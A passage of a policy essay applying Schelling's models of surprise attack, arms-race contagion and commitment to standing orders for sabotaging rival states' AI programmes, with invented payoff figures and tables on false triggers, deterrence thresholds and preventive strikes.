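A reaction slope can also be negative. A rival that makes its warning system more sensitive is more likely to attack by mistake (its B rises), which is a reason to be more alert. But it is also harder to surprise (its R rises), so a state that attacks it after a false alarm gains less. If R rises a lot and B only a little, the sensible response is to become less alert. Schelling's spiral therefore occurs only if extra alertness makes the rival more dangerous without making it much harder to surprise.

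Foresight does not remove the problem, because each government still leaves the harm its false alarms do to the other out of its calculation. In the step-by-step process, each government adjusts to the other without foreseeing the reply. Schelling also tried a version in which neither can see the other's setting. Each knows what the other's equipment can do and chooses its own setting by reasoning about what the other will choose. Any resting point of the step-by-step process is also an equilibrium of this version, meaning that neither side could gain by changing its setting alone.

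An agreement could remove it. If both sides have the same A and must have identical warning systems, the best arrangement when h is below 1 is to have no warning systems. With h at 0.5 and A at 0.05, the chance that either side attacks would then be about 10%. With h at 2, the two sides could not give up warning systems, because a side that could count on surprise would attack. The two governments could still agree on a setting just sensitive enough to make an attack unattractive, but neither could verify that the other was using it. Much of the setting consists of instructions about how long to wait for more evidence, which satellites cannot photograph. A government that discovered cheating only when bombers arrived would be too late to object.

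Other possible attackers also limit how far two rivals can relax. Schelling imagined two armed watchmen patrolling the same building, each tempted to shoot at any figure he meets in the dark. They would be safer if both hesitated longer, but neither wants to hesitate very long because a burglar may be in the building. Schelling credited Arthur Lee Burns with a more sinister case, in which a third party deliberately provokes a war through an act that the two rivals cannot trace to it.

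### Small doubts about what a rival wants

In the warning model, governments know each other's payoffs but make mistakes about events. Fear can also spread without mistakes if each government is unsure what the other wants. This uncertainty undermines the all-or-none result of Schelling's first game, in which fear added nothing below a known limit.

In the arms-race game of Baliga and Sjöström, two governments choose at the same moment, and if neither builds new weapons, both get 0. A government that builds pays a cost, c, which only it knows and which may be political or moral as well as financial. It gains μ if it alone has the weapons, and it loses d if the rival alone has them. If p is the chance that the rival builds, a government builds when

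c ≤ (1 − p)μ + pd.

The right-hand side is what the weapons are worth to it on average, and it grows with p.

Take μ as 0.4 and d as 10, and suppose that each government thinks the other's cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 8. A government with a cost below 0.4 builds whatever the rival does. Only 5% of possible governments are like this, and the other 95% would prefer that neither side build. But each government now knows that the chance of facing a rival that builds is at least 0.05, so building is worthwhile at any cost up to

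0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.88.

Governments with costs up to 0.88 make up 11% of the range, so p is at least 0.11. Repeating the calculation with that value raises the limit to about 1.46, which covers 18% of the range. Further rounds raise the share to 27%, 37%, 50%, 65% and 82%, and the next covers everyone. Both governments build, even if each has a high cost and would have been content without the weapons. All of this reasoning happens before either has acted, and without any bad news about the other.

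Each rise in the share of governments that build causes a further rise 1.2 times as large, so the process has no resting point, as with reaction slopes of 1.2. The general condition, when μ is small, is F(c)d ≥ c at every cost c, where F(c) is the share of possible governments with a cost of c or less. The example meets this condition because F(c) rises quickly enough with c. If the 5% stayed as they were and the other 95% had costs between 4 and 8, the first round would again raise the limit to 0.88, but no government would have a cost between 0.4 and 0.88, so the contagion would stop and the 95% could safely refrain.

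The doubt that starts the contagion can be extremely small. If costs are spread evenly, the outcome is the same whether hostile governments make up 5% of the range or 0.1%. But each government's uncertainty about the other's cost has to be wide. If each were almost certain that the other's cost was close to 5, a tiny chance of hostility would not start the contagion. Both governments must also be in doubt, so the contagion would not occur if one government's cost were public knowledge.

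Baliga and Sjöström suggest that the same model can describe a choice between attacking and holding back. If it is applied to paired commitments, the hidden cost would be whatever makes a government reluctant to attack, such as its leaders' fear of retaliation or their doubts about what an AI breakthrough would bring. These are much harder for rivals to observe than data centres. But the contagion also depends on how widely that reluctance could vary, and two states that have dealt with each other for decades may know enough about each other to stop it early.

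### What talk can change

Governments do little to reassure each other by announcing that they have no hostile intentions, because even one that plans to build weapons wants its rival to refrain and so has every reason to say the same. If the more peaceful half of all governments declared themselves peaceful and the more aggressive half admitted to being aggressive, the aggressive ones would do better to lie. Baliga and Sjöström proved that the arms race then occurs with certainty.

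They found a less obvious pattern of messages that works. Governments fall into three groups according to their cost of building. "Very tough" governments have the lowest costs and intend to build almost regardless of what the rival says, so they send a conciliatory message to keep the rival unarmed. "Normal" governments have high costs and send a conciliatory message sincerely. "Fairly tough" governments are in between. They mostly want to do whatever the rival does, and they send an aggressive message. If both messages are aggressive, neither side builds, because each has shown that it belongs to the middle group and is willing to refrain if the other does. If the messages differ, both sides build. If both are conciliatory, normal governments refrain and very tough ones build.

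Removing the middle group from the conciliatory governments stops fear from spreading, because the governments it would have spread to next are no longer there. A normal government still runs some risk of trusting a very tough one. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of Hitler, who in 1935 signed a naval agreement with Britain that he did not intend to respect.

With the numbers used above, 19% of governments in the model are very tough, 17% are fairly tough and 64% are normal. When two governments exchange messages, both refrain from arming 44% of the time, only one arms 24% of the time, and both arm the rest of the time. Without messages, they never both refrain. Communication helps more as hostile governments become rarer.

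| Share that would build whatever happened | Both refrain without messages | Both refrain with messages |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 44% |
| 0.5% | 0% | 73% |
| 0.05% | 0% | 90% |

These figures depend on both governments understanding the messages in the same way and expecting the same pattern of replies. Baliga and Sjöström also found other patterns, including one that leaves both sides unarmed only about half the time even when hostile governments are extremely rare. Talk of this kind also doesn't fix an imperfect warning system, because assurances of goodwill don't help a radar operator tell a bomber from a seagull. It also wouldn't help if the first-strike advantage were so large that a government would attack even a rival it expected to wait, because there would be no misunderstanding to clear up.

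### Reading the same evidence differently

Two governments with identical preferences can still be unsure of each other because each makes its own estimate of the same facts. *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, 2008) models two groups that repeatedly choose between peace and attack. Neither group knows exactly how much peace is worth. Each receives a very accurate estimate, but the two estimates differ slightly, and neither group sees the other's.

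Suppose each group attacks if its estimate falls below some cut-off, and consider a group whose estimate is exactly at the cut-off. The other group's estimate is about as likely to be lower as higher, so the first group faces a roughly even chance of attack. More accurate estimates don't change this, since they bring the two estimates closer together without either group learning which is lower. The first group will hold back only if doing so is worthwhile when the chance of being attacked is roughly even.

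With Schelling's original payoffs and even odds that the other side attacks, holding back is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × h and attacking is worth 0.5 × h, so holding back is better only if h is below 0.5. If h is 0.6, two governments with no chance of error hold back. If their estimates differ slightly, they attack, although each is almost certain that peace is worth more than a successful surprise.

This is the same as requiring that Ellsberg's critical risk, the chance of attack at which a government is indifferent between striking and waiting, exceed one half. Ellsberg left open how a government estimates the chance of attack, but Chassang and Padro i Miquel's model determines that estimate for the government at the cut-off.

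The two losses behind the critical risk correspond to two motives for attack, which Chassang and Padro i Miquel call predatory and preemptive. The predatory motive is the temptation to attack a peaceful rival, and the preemptive motive is the fear of waiting while the rival attacks. If everyone knows the facts, only the predatory motive decides whether peace is possible. If the two sides' information differs slightly, both motives matter, and weapons that reduce the temptation may increase the fear. In the invented figures below, peace is worth 1 and each addition to both sides' arsenals makes war worse for everyone.

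| Weapons on both sides | Attacking first | Both attacking | Suffering a surprise attack | Loss from attacking a peaceful rival | Loss from waiting while the rival attacks | Can peace survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | yes |
| More | 0.2 | −0.2 | −1.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | no |
| Enough to destroy both | −10 | −10.1 | −10.2 | 11 | 0.1 | yes |

In the second row, attacking a peaceful rival is less tempting than before, but a surprise attack does so much more damage to its victim that neither side dares wait. In the last row, it hardly matters who attacks first. Chassang and Padro i Miquel suggested this is why nuclear weapons may have kept the Cold War from turning into direct fighting, while semi-automatic weapons seem to have fuelled civil wars in Africa. This is only a possible explanation, because they did not fit the model to data from either case.

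They also found that unequal strength can make peace easier. A much stronger side has little to fear from waiting, and a much weaker one gains little by striking first. But the weaker side must keep enough weapons to deter an attack. A state could not meet this condition if its rival had a decisive advantage in AI.

In all these models, a government that expects an attack becomes more willing to attack. But if war would be ruinous and striking first would do little to limit the damage, a government that expects an attack may prefer to back down. According to *The strategy and technology of conflict* (2020), aggression on one side encourages aggression on the other when conflict does little harm and the first-mover advantage is large, and discourages it otherwise. A full nuclear war would be ruinous, so expecting one should make both governments more cautious. Sabotage of a data centre may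 be different. If Stokes is right that a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation, the harm could be small enough for fear to encourage attack, provided that striking first also brought a large advantage.

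## What changes when both responses are fixed in advance?

Schelling's governments watch each other and decide as they go whether to attack or how alert to be. A and B have made most of those decisions beforehand, and progress in a laboratory sets their forces in motion. Schelling did not analyse this case. Extending his models to it takes three steps that are not his:

- A fixed rule moves the spiral to the times when governments write or revise their orders.
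- A peaceful rival can set off a response simply by making progress.
- One side's response can set off the other's.

The calculations about A and B also apply his reasoning to invented numbers.

### Why the spiral moves to the review

In the warning model, fear spread because each government could make its equipment more sensitive when the other did. An order that nobody can change during a crisis rules this out. If A's order requires two independent intelligence reports, it still requires two when A's ministers are frightened. When both governments' orders are fixed, both reaction slopes are zero and a disturbance does not grow.

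When a response is fixed in advance, nobody can relax the order if the evidence looks odd. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system wrongly reported an American nuclear strike, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a computer error and did not report it. In *Out of the Loop*, a study of automated nuclear threats, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) use his case to show what could happen if people trusted a machine that was wrong. An officer under a strict standing order would have had to pass the warning on.

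Few orders would be that strict. As Schwartz and Horowitz point out, people must design and activate even an automated launch system, and they may be able to override it. A's president has 72 hours to cancel the order, with some loss of reputation. The easier it is to cancel, the less B will believe that the order will be carried out, and the more Schelling's original models apply.

Governments can revise their orders between crises, and fear can build up again as they do. It builds differently than in the warning model, because a trigger based on monitoring B's laboratory does not help A detect B's bombers. For example, if A accepts weaker evidence of a breakthrough, B has more reason to hide its computers, and A then has to rely on even weaker evidence.

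Suppose A reviews its order every year and its analysts raise a false alarm in 2% of months. At the first review A tightens the order, and the rate rises to 3%. B responds by hiding more of its computers, so A tightens the order again at the next review, which adds 0.8 of a percentage point. Each later addition is 80% of the one before. The rate passes 5% after five reviews and levels off at 7%. If each addition were larger than the last, the rate would not level off. This is Schelling's multiplier again, but it works over years instead of hours. That gives diplomats time to interrupt it, though no single review looks like a crisis that would bring them together.

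Fear of being struck first could also lead each state to shorten its deadline for responding. If B's forces could disable A's cyber command within 48 hours, A might be unable to carry out a response that takes 72 hours. A might then cut its deadline to 36 hours, and B might cut its own to 24. Each cut leaves less time to check the report that triggers the response.

There is some evidence that such orders would harden public opinion on the other side. In Schwartz and Horowitz's surveys of the British public, people saw the threatening country as more dangerous when its nuclear threat was backed by an automated system than when the threat was vague. They also supported military spending more and disarmament less. The scenario was a future Russian invasion of Estonia, so the result shows only how people might react to a similar threat over AI.

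### A peaceful rival can cross the line

In Schelling's models, a perfect warning system would never go off against a government that prefers peace and makes no mistakes. But a perfect system for watching B's laboratory would go off as soon as the laboratory crossed the line, even if B wanted only better medicines or higher profits. Better intelligence therefore reduces false triggers, but it can't make the arrangement safe unless B also stops before the line.

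The MAIM proposal has a trigger of this kind. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) expect states to disable threatening AI projects rather than wait for a rival to turn a superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) into a weapon. They describe what states would choose to do, which need not involve standing orders, but a standing order to do the same thing would have the same trigger.

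An order to halt an AI programme looks harder to enforce than a threat against invasion because, as Schelling argued, it is easier to keep a rival from starting something than to make it stop. In his example, a driver who parks across a road leaves the other driver to decide whether to collide, whereas a driver who wants a parked car to move has to arrange to hit it unless it does. B's programme is already running, with staff, customers and momentum, and to obey A's order B's government has to halt it visibly, under a foreign threat.

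In *An Essay on Bargaining*, first published in 1956, Schelling also described how a rival can get around a threat by acting in small steps. If the threatened response comes only in one large size, no single step may seem to justify it. AI research can advance this way, with each model a little better than the last. To be believable, the threat then has to be tied to something visible, even if it is harmless in itself. Schelling's examples were penalties for carrying weapons instead of using them, and for being near a crime instead of committing it. A's order might set a limit on electricity use. B could then continue its research below the limit by splitting its training among smaller sites, or it could exceed the limit with an ordinary commercial service and be attacked for it.

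A must also announce its order early enough, because a threat cannot deter someone who is already committed to the act. If B's laboratory has handed most of its research to AI systems before A publishes its order, and B's government cannot undo this in time, the order only makes the attack certain. Schelling observed that after a deterrent threat has failed, both sides would like to find a way out of it but may be unable to agree on one. Under a fixed order, they have 72 hours to reach an agreement.

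### How often two orders would go off

If A's analysts wrongly report a crossing in 2% of months, and each month is independent of the last, the chance of 24 months without a false report is 0.98^24, or about 0.62. A therefore has a 38% chance of attacking by mistake within two years. If B's analysts are equally unreliable and their errors are independent of A's, the chance that neither side attacks by mistake is 0.62 × 0.62, or about 0.38, which leaves a 62% chance that at least one does.

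A mistaken attack may then set off the other side's order. B's order depends on a breakthrough at A's laboratory, but B's analysts may mistake signs of an attack for signs of a breakthrough. They might find intrusion tools in B's data centres that no known programmer could have written, and conclude that A's AI wrote them. Or A might move its own research underground just before attacking, which B's analysts might take as a sign of a breakthrough. If one side's attack sets off the other's order half the time, a two-sided exchange follows in about 31% of cases.

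| False triggers per month, each side | A attacks by mistake within two years | At least one side does | The attack sets off the other side's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 5% | 2% |
| 0.5% | 11% | 21% | 11% |
| 2% | 38% | 62% | 31% |
| 5% | 71% | 91% | 46% |

The outcome depends heavily on this rate, which nobody has measured because no known system of this kind exists. A reviewer like Petrov who caught nine false alarms out of ten would reduce a rate of 2% to 0.2%, and A's chance of attacking by mistake from 38% to about 5%. The last column leaves out the danger that, if both orders stayed in force after an unanswered attack, the other side could still misfire later independently. At 2% a month, this would raise the chance that both attack from 31% to 38%.

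If each laboratory also has a 1% chance per month of actually crossing the line without meaning to, A's chance of attacking within two years rises from 38% to 52%, and the chance that at least one side attacks rises from 62% to 77%. A constant 1% is probably too optimistic. A laboratory that keeps improving gets closer to a fixed line every month, so its chance of crossing should grow.

The two sides' mistakes may also coincide. Both intelligence services might misread the same scientific result, or use similar AI systems to analyse their evidence. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of what can go wrong when many AI systems interact, recommends using a variety of models and watching for correlated behaviour. Suppose half of all false triggers come from causes that mislead both services in the same month. The chance that at least one side attacks falls to about 52%, because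 some of the mistakes overlap. But there is a 21% chance that both attack in the same month, even if neither attack sets off the other.

The "flash crash" of 2010 is a real case of linked automated responses. Trading programs reacted to one another in a loop that nobody had expected, and about a trillion dollars of stock market value disappeared within minutes. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* emphasises speed, because competition had led firms to use programs that acted much faster than the people supervising them. A 72-hour order would give people much more time than the traders had, but the pressure to shorten deadlines would use it up. The damage would also last longer, since the market recovered but a bombed power station would have to be rebuilt.

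### How likely detection has to be

The orders may still be worth their risks if they keep both laboratories below the line. Suppose B would gain 10 by crossing undetected and would lose 30 if A attacked. If q is the chance that A detects the crossing and attacks, crossing is worth

(1 − q) × 10 − q × 30

to B, and holding back is worth 0. B holds back only if q is above 0.25. Schelling derived the same condition for any threat that a government carries out only some of the time. The chance has to be greater than 1/(1 + X), where X is the rival's loss divided by its gain. Here X is 3.

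According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), stability between states that deter each other by sabotage requires each side to see enough of the other's programme and be able to damage it. Suppose A notices a crossing half the time. If its attack succeeds 60% of the time, q is 0.3 and B holds back. If it succeeds only 40% of the time, q is 0.2 and B crosses.

Deterrence is harder when B expects a larger gain or a milder response. If B expected a decisive advantage worth 90, q would have to exceed 75%. If sabotage reduced B's payoff by only 5, q would have to exceed 67% to deter B from pursuing a gain of 10. A threat of sabotage therefore depends on very good intelligence.

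False triggers weaken the threat because they punish B even if it obeys. If f is the chance that A attacks a B that has held back, holding back is worth −30f, and B obeys only if

q > 0.25 + 0.75f.

With f at 38%, q has to be above 54%. A could try to raise q by accepting weaker evidence, but that would also raise f. Schelling compared this to a watchdog that is more likely to bite passers-by if it is more likely to bite burglars.

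The same reasoning bears on an argument that nuclear deterrence has no counterpart in AI. In a nuclear standoff, according to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a first strike pays only if the prize is larger than

(I + (1 − π)D) / π,

where π is the chance that the strike disarms the victim, D is the damage from retaliation and I is a fixed cost of acting. If I is 5 and D is 100, the prize has to exceed 110 when π is 0.5, and 950 when π is 0.1. In a race to AGI, the paper argues, nobody can credibly threaten a second strike. A state that waits does not make a catastrophe any less likely, so even a very large expected disaster gives it no reason to wait. Paired commitments are an attempt to supply that reason, since B makes an attack by A less likely by holding back. Frequent false triggers take some of it away again, because B is then in danger whatever it does.

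The risk of a mistaken attack also affects whether A should issue the order. In the example from the beginning, A counted B's breakthrough as a loss of 50 and an attack on B as a loss of 60. Even if the order deters B perfectly, a 38% chance of a mistaken attack gives A an expected loss of 23. The order therefore benefits A only if B would otherwise have at least a 46% chance of reaching the breakthrough within the two years. If B replies with a matching order, and A counts each mistaken attack by B as a loss of 30, the required chance rises to 69%.

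### A reason to disable the response first

So far B has had two choices, to cross or to hold back. It has a third, which is to disable A's cyber units and airfields before it crosses. If q is 0.5, simply crossing is worth −10 to B, and the threat works. But if B has an 80% chance of disabling the response, and A attacks whenever B fails, then attacking first and crossing afterwards is worth

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2.

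B goes ahead. It needs a success rate above 75%, because it has to bring its own chance of being attacked below 25%.

False triggers give B a motive to attack A's response forces even if B doesn't want the breakthrough. If there is a 38% chance that A attacks by mistake, B loses 11.5 on average by holding back, and would do better to attack if it had more than a 62% chance of disabling those forces. If B also wanted the breakthrough, that threshold would fall to 46%. These figures leave out the diplomatic and military consequences of attacking, which could be severe. Still, they conflict with the usual idea of a deterrent, because A's threat gives B a reason to attack A.

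Automated systems may be especially exposed to hacking. Schwartz and Horowitz list it among the main worries about automating nuclear forces, since a state could try to switch off a rival's ability to retaliate before attacking. A third party could also hack an automated system to start a war between its enemies. Disconnecting a system from the internet isn't a complete defence, as the American and Israeli cyberattack on Iran's nuclear facility at Natanz showed.

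A might respond by amending its order so that any intrusion into its command network counts as a trigger. That would make B's plan riskier, but it would also raise the rate of false triggers, because spies break into military networks too, and A's officers might not be able to tell spying from preparation for an attack. The change would also link the two orders directly, since anything B's cyber command did inside A's networks could set off A's response.

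### Secret orders and declared ones

B acts on its own estimate of the chance of attack, which may be wrong. Suppose the real chance is 60%, but A has kept its order secret and B's leaders put the chance at 20%. They think crossing is worth 2, so they cross. It is actually worth −14, and A has to carry out an attack it would have preferred to avoid. A secret order carries all the danger of an attack triggered by a mistake or a true crossing, but it deters no one. Schelling called a commitment a needless surrender of flexibility unless the other side could see and understand it. If A's leaders wanted only to stop B's programme and didn't mind attacking, they might still prefer secrecy, but their order would then be a plan for a preventive attack.

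Some evidence suggests that declaring an automatic response makes a threat more credible. Schwartz and Horowitz asked British members of parliament and members of the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and warned NATO not to help. Respondents found explicit nuclear threats more credible than vague ones and were more willing to give in to them. Automated threats did better than explicit threats under human control on at least some measures in each of the three samples, but the results were inconsistent. The public, but not the politicians, thought automation made accidental nuclear use more likely. If governments think like those politicians, they may adopt automated responses without weighing the risk of accidents.

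After declaring an order, A still has to convince B that it would carry it out. Schelling noted in a footnote on this dilemma that evidence of a commitment or a capability can help the rival defeat it. A could publish what its spies see to convince B that it would notice a crossing, but B would then look for the leak. A could show that it had planted software in the controls of B's power stations, but B's engineers would then remove it. A could instead publish the trigger and the response while hiding how it would detect a crossing and deliver the response, but B would then have to take A's word that it could do both. That is enough only if B's estimate of q stays high enough for B to hold back.

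### Commitments made out of sight of each other

A government that intends to declare its order may still decide on it before knowing what the other government has decided. Schelling imagined a country where "cross my heart" makes any offer binding. Whoever speaks first wins the bargain, because the other can only accept or get nothing. If they bargain by letter, each may sign a binding offer before the other's arrives. The sale then fails because the offers don't match and neither can be withdrawn.

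The same can happen to A and B. In the same week, A's president signs an order to attack if B moves its laboratory underground, and B's parliament passes a law that requires the move by the end of the year. Each government hoped the other would have to adapt to a decision already made. Either would probably have chosen differently if it had known of the other's decision before making its own.

*Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2008) models such collisions with two negotiators who can each bind themselves at a low cost. If attempts to commit never fail, three outcomes remain possible. In two of them one negotiator gets everything, and the third has a high probability of conflict. In *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), commitments last for a while, and both sides begin with incompatible positions and agree only when one side's commitment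 lapses. The more quickly commitments lapse, the more equal the agreement. A and B might not reach an agreement, since a trigger could set off an attack before either order expired.

In *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo explains why AI systems that choose only by expected consequences would bind themselves so early. They give in to credible threats, and they make threats when they expect the victim to give in. Each therefore gains by committing before it learns what the other has committed to, although both would be better off if they first learned more. In his example, two AI systems each resolve to punish bullying but draw the line between a fair demand and bullying in slightly different places. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into war. Two governments that define a breakthrough slightly differently could end up in the same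 position.

Whether an agent commits "first" in Kokotajlo's sense depends on how much it knew about the other when it committed, not on clock time, so ignorance can be an advantage. Schelling had also noticed this advantage. A person known to be unreachable by messages cannot be deterred from committing, and the other side has to be careful for both. A government that wanted to bind itself might therefore delay talks with its rival until it had signed the order.

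Writers disagree about how serious the problem is. Kokotajlo was not certain that it was a big one. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems, warns that credible commitments could let several parties lock in incompatible demands, but also sees new ways to cooperate. A 2025 post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, predicts that superintelligent machines will avoid such races and gives one method a 75% chance of working, but this would not help ministries whose officials draft the orders themselves.

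An experiment in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) gives more reason for hope. Pairs of people bargained over 12 euros, and if they failed to agree, one got 2 euros and the other got nothing. In one version, both could simultaneously and irrevocably commit to a minimum share. In theory, this can lead to deadlock, but most players committed to an even split, and in the later rounds pairs lost almost no money to disagreement. They lost more without commitments. However, the players had an obvious fair division and many rounds of practice, though with a different partner each time. Two governments have no such obvious line for an AI breakthrough and may get no practice.

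### Trip wires as a matter of chance

During the Cold War, strategists called the American troops in Europe a trip wire, because a Soviet attack would kill Americans and bring the United States into the war even if it wanted to stay out. Schelling pictured a series of wires, each connected to a chance mechanism, with the daily risk of general war rising as the invader passed from one to the next. Both sides would know that neither fully controlled the outcome. He thought the usual question, whether the trip wire would work, was the wrong one because it allowed for only two extremes.

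A threat that creates a risk of disaster can be believable where a threat of certain destruction is not. For example, if one of two people in a rowing boat says he will drown them both unless the other rows, the other won't believe him. If he rocks the boat instead, the danger is real even though he hasn't decided to drown anyone.

A's order looks like a simple tripwire, but it depends on analysts who may miss the sign, officers who may hesitate and a president who may change her mind. B therefore faces a risk of attack that probably rises as its laboratory advances. B's leaders can stop at any point, but the total risk they have run grows until they do. Suppose A's chance of attacking is 1% a month while B is building new data centres, 3% once AI systems do half of B's research, and 10% once they do nearly all of it. If each stage lasts six months, the total risk is 6% by the end of the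 first, 22% by the end of the second and 58% by the end of the third.

An uncertain response can also be less risky for the state that threatens it. Schelling showed that a government that fears its threat may fail, or be carried out by accident, should threaten the smallest probability that still deters. Suppose A always detects a crossing but would act on only 40% of its analysts' reports, chosen at random. Its chance of a mistaken attack within two years falls from 38% to about 18%. To be deterred, B must now expect a chance of attack above 38% if it crosses, so a 40% threat is just enough. A president would probably not sign an order that left an attack to chance. Hesitation may have a similar effect, but only if it is as common after a false report as after a true one, and B has to guess how common it is.

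The governments could learn little about the danger from a few years without an attack. As Schelling put it, a person who survives one turn at Russian roulette has no reason to think the game is safe. If each side had a 2% chance of a false trigger each month, there would still be a 38% chance of two years without an attack. Officials might take those years as proof that the orders worked, and make them stricter at the next review.

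### When the orders lead to a spiral, a first strike or restraint

The thresholds in the table assume that B gains 10 by crossing and loses 30 if A attacks.

| Condition | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can change the orders in a crisis, but each review answers the rival's last one | Spiral over years | Concealment and shorter deadlines make the triggers less reliable |
| Leaders can tighten the orders during a crisis | Spiral within the crisis | Schelling's warning model applies again |
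| B has more than a 75% chance of disabling A's response, or less if false triggers are common | First strike by B | B can cross afterwards, or end the danger of a mistaken attack |
| One side's response counts as a trigger for the other | Exchange after a single error | Neither government decides again |
| The order is secret, or the rival has already committed itself to crossing | Attack after a true crossing | The threat comes too late or goes unheard |
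| Detection and attack are likelier than 25%, false triggers are rare, the response can survive an attack, and both laboratories can see the line and stop | Restraint | Crossing costs more than holding back, and holding back is safe |

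## What would a state gain by striking a rival's AI programme first?

In Schelling's account, rivals attack out of fear because waiting is dangerous. Bombers destroyed on the ground cannot retaliate, so the side that strikes first escapes much of the damage it would otherwise suffer. Destroying a rival's data centres doesn't remove its ability to retaliate. If A destroys B's data centres, B loses computing power and its AI programme may be delayed, but it keeps its missiles, its submarines and most of its cyber units, and it can attack A's data centres the next day.

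### What the victim can still do

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each state loses 20 if the other destroys its data centres, gains 12 from destroying the other's, and gets 0 if neither strikes. Let r be the chance that the victim of a first strike can still destroy the attacker's data centres. On average, the state that strikes first gets 12 − 20r and its victim gets −20 + 12r. If both strike at the same moment, each gets −8.

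| Chance that the victim can respond (r) | Striking first | Being struck first | First-strike advantage | A government strikes if it puts the risk of attack above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −8 | −8 | 0 | never strikes |
| 90% | −6 | −9.2 | 3.2 | 83% |
| 80% | −4 | −10.4 | 6.4 | 63% |
| 70% | −2 | −11.6 | 9.6 | 36% |
| 50% | 2 | −14 | 16 | strikes even if it expects peace |

If the victim can always respond, it makes no difference who goes first, and neither government has a reason to strike out of fear. The last column shows Ellsberg's critical risk, the probability of being attacked above which a government would strike first. If the victim has a 90% chance of being able to respond, a government strikes only if it is fairly sure that an attack is coming. At 70%, it strikes if it thinks the chance of an attack is just over one in three. Below 60%, it does better by striking even if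 its rival is peaceful.

These figures leave out nuclear weapons. Suppose any exchange over data centres has a 2% chance of becoming a nuclear war in which each side loses 1,000. This lowers the expected value of every outcome except peace by 20. The critical risk in the 70% row rises from 36% to 86%. In the 50% row, a government that would have struck even a peaceful rival now strikes only if it puts the risk of attack above 75%. Nuclear weapons therefore make governments less willing to strike, but they don't restrain one that is certain an attack is coming, because it expects to face the nuclear danger whether or not it strikes first.

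### When striking first could still pay

The victim would be less likely to respond if AI ran its defences or its counter-attack. Suppose B's cyber command depends on AI systems in the same data centres that A wants to shut down. By destroying them, A would also weaken B's ability to hit back. B's leaders would know this and be afraid to wait, so Schelling's reciprocal fear could arise between the two states. B could reduce the danger by running its military systems on separate computers in several places. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends greater resilience of this general kind as part of a ride-out posture.

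The political scientist James Fearon considers a related case in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House and the research organisation RAND. If only one state could detect every intrusion into its own networks and disable its rival's military communications, its conventional forces might temporarily gain a large advantage. If both states could break into each other's systems, neither could be sure that a complex operation would work. Fearon thinks this might make war slightly less likely.

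A state may also be tempted to strike because its chance of success is about to fall. It may have covert access to the rival's systems that the rival's engineers are likely to find soon. Or the rival may be about to move its computers underground or spread its training runs over many sites.

Suppose state A sees a 40% chance that state B's AI programme will lead to a breakthrough that does A 50 units of harm. A strike would do A 12 units of harm, including from retaliation, and would have a 70% chance of stopping the programme. In six months A will know whether B is on course for the breakthrough.

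| A's choice | Expected loss to A |
|---|---|
| Never strike | 0.4 × 50 = 20 |
| Strike now | 12 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 50 = 18 |
| Wait, and strike only if B is on course, with a 70% chance of success | 0.4 × (12 + 0.3 × 50) = 10.8 |
| Wait, and strike only if B is on course, with a 20% chance of success | 0.4 × (12 + 0.8 × 50) = 20.8 |

A does best to wait if a strike's chance of success will stay at 70%, but to strike now if that chance will drop to 20%, even though there is a 60% chance that B would never have reached a breakthrough. Moving underground protects B once the work is finished, but until then it gives A a reason to strike before the move is complete.

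This is prevention, whereas the case in which AI runs the counter-attack leads to preemption. But prevention can also lead to preemption. If B's leaders learn that A is about to lose its access, they have good reason to expect an attack and may strike A's forces first.

Even a successful strike may gain a state little time. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy article on artificial superintelligence (ASI), Delaney counts attacks on an AI programme as effective if they delay it by at least six months. If state A is four months behind state B and sets B back by six, A ends up two months ahead. B then has the same reason to attack that A had.

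### A promise the stronger state cannot make

In Schelling's game, peace fails only if someone may attack in error or misjudges the other side. In 1995 Fearon described how war can also start without a mistake, when one state is growing stronger and cannot commit to how it will behave later. The political scientist Robert Powell developed this explanation in 2006.

Suppose A and B are in dispute over something worth 100. Today each has an even chance of winning a war, which would cost each side 10, so fighting now is worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 to each. After a breakthrough, B would win 95% of the time, and fighting would be worth −5 to A. A would then have to accept whatever B offered. B could promise today to leave A 45 and keep 55, which both would prefer to war, but once B is strong it can break the promise and take everything. A foresees this and fights now for its 40. B also gets 40,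 instead of the 55 it could have had if it were able to bind itself to the promise.

B cannot promise what it will do after a breakthrough, so A instead uses the threat in its standing order to deter B from reaching one.

In the example, B gains 45 by breaking its promise, so the promise is believable only if the penalty for breaking it is greater than 45. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States might make such a promise to its adversaries, and argue that AI makes this harder than usual. A penalty that looks large now may look trivial to a state that AI has made far richer and stronger. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country gained from it. Other states normally punish a broken promise in later dealings, but a dominant state may no longer need those dealings.

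The other reason is that a government's intentions can change. New leaders take office, and existing leaders may want more once they are able to get it. B's adversaries may believe its present government and still fear the next one. Delaney considers whether the United States could build AI systems that refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and that block any new AI without the same restriction. He thinks Washington might be reluctant to limit itself that much.

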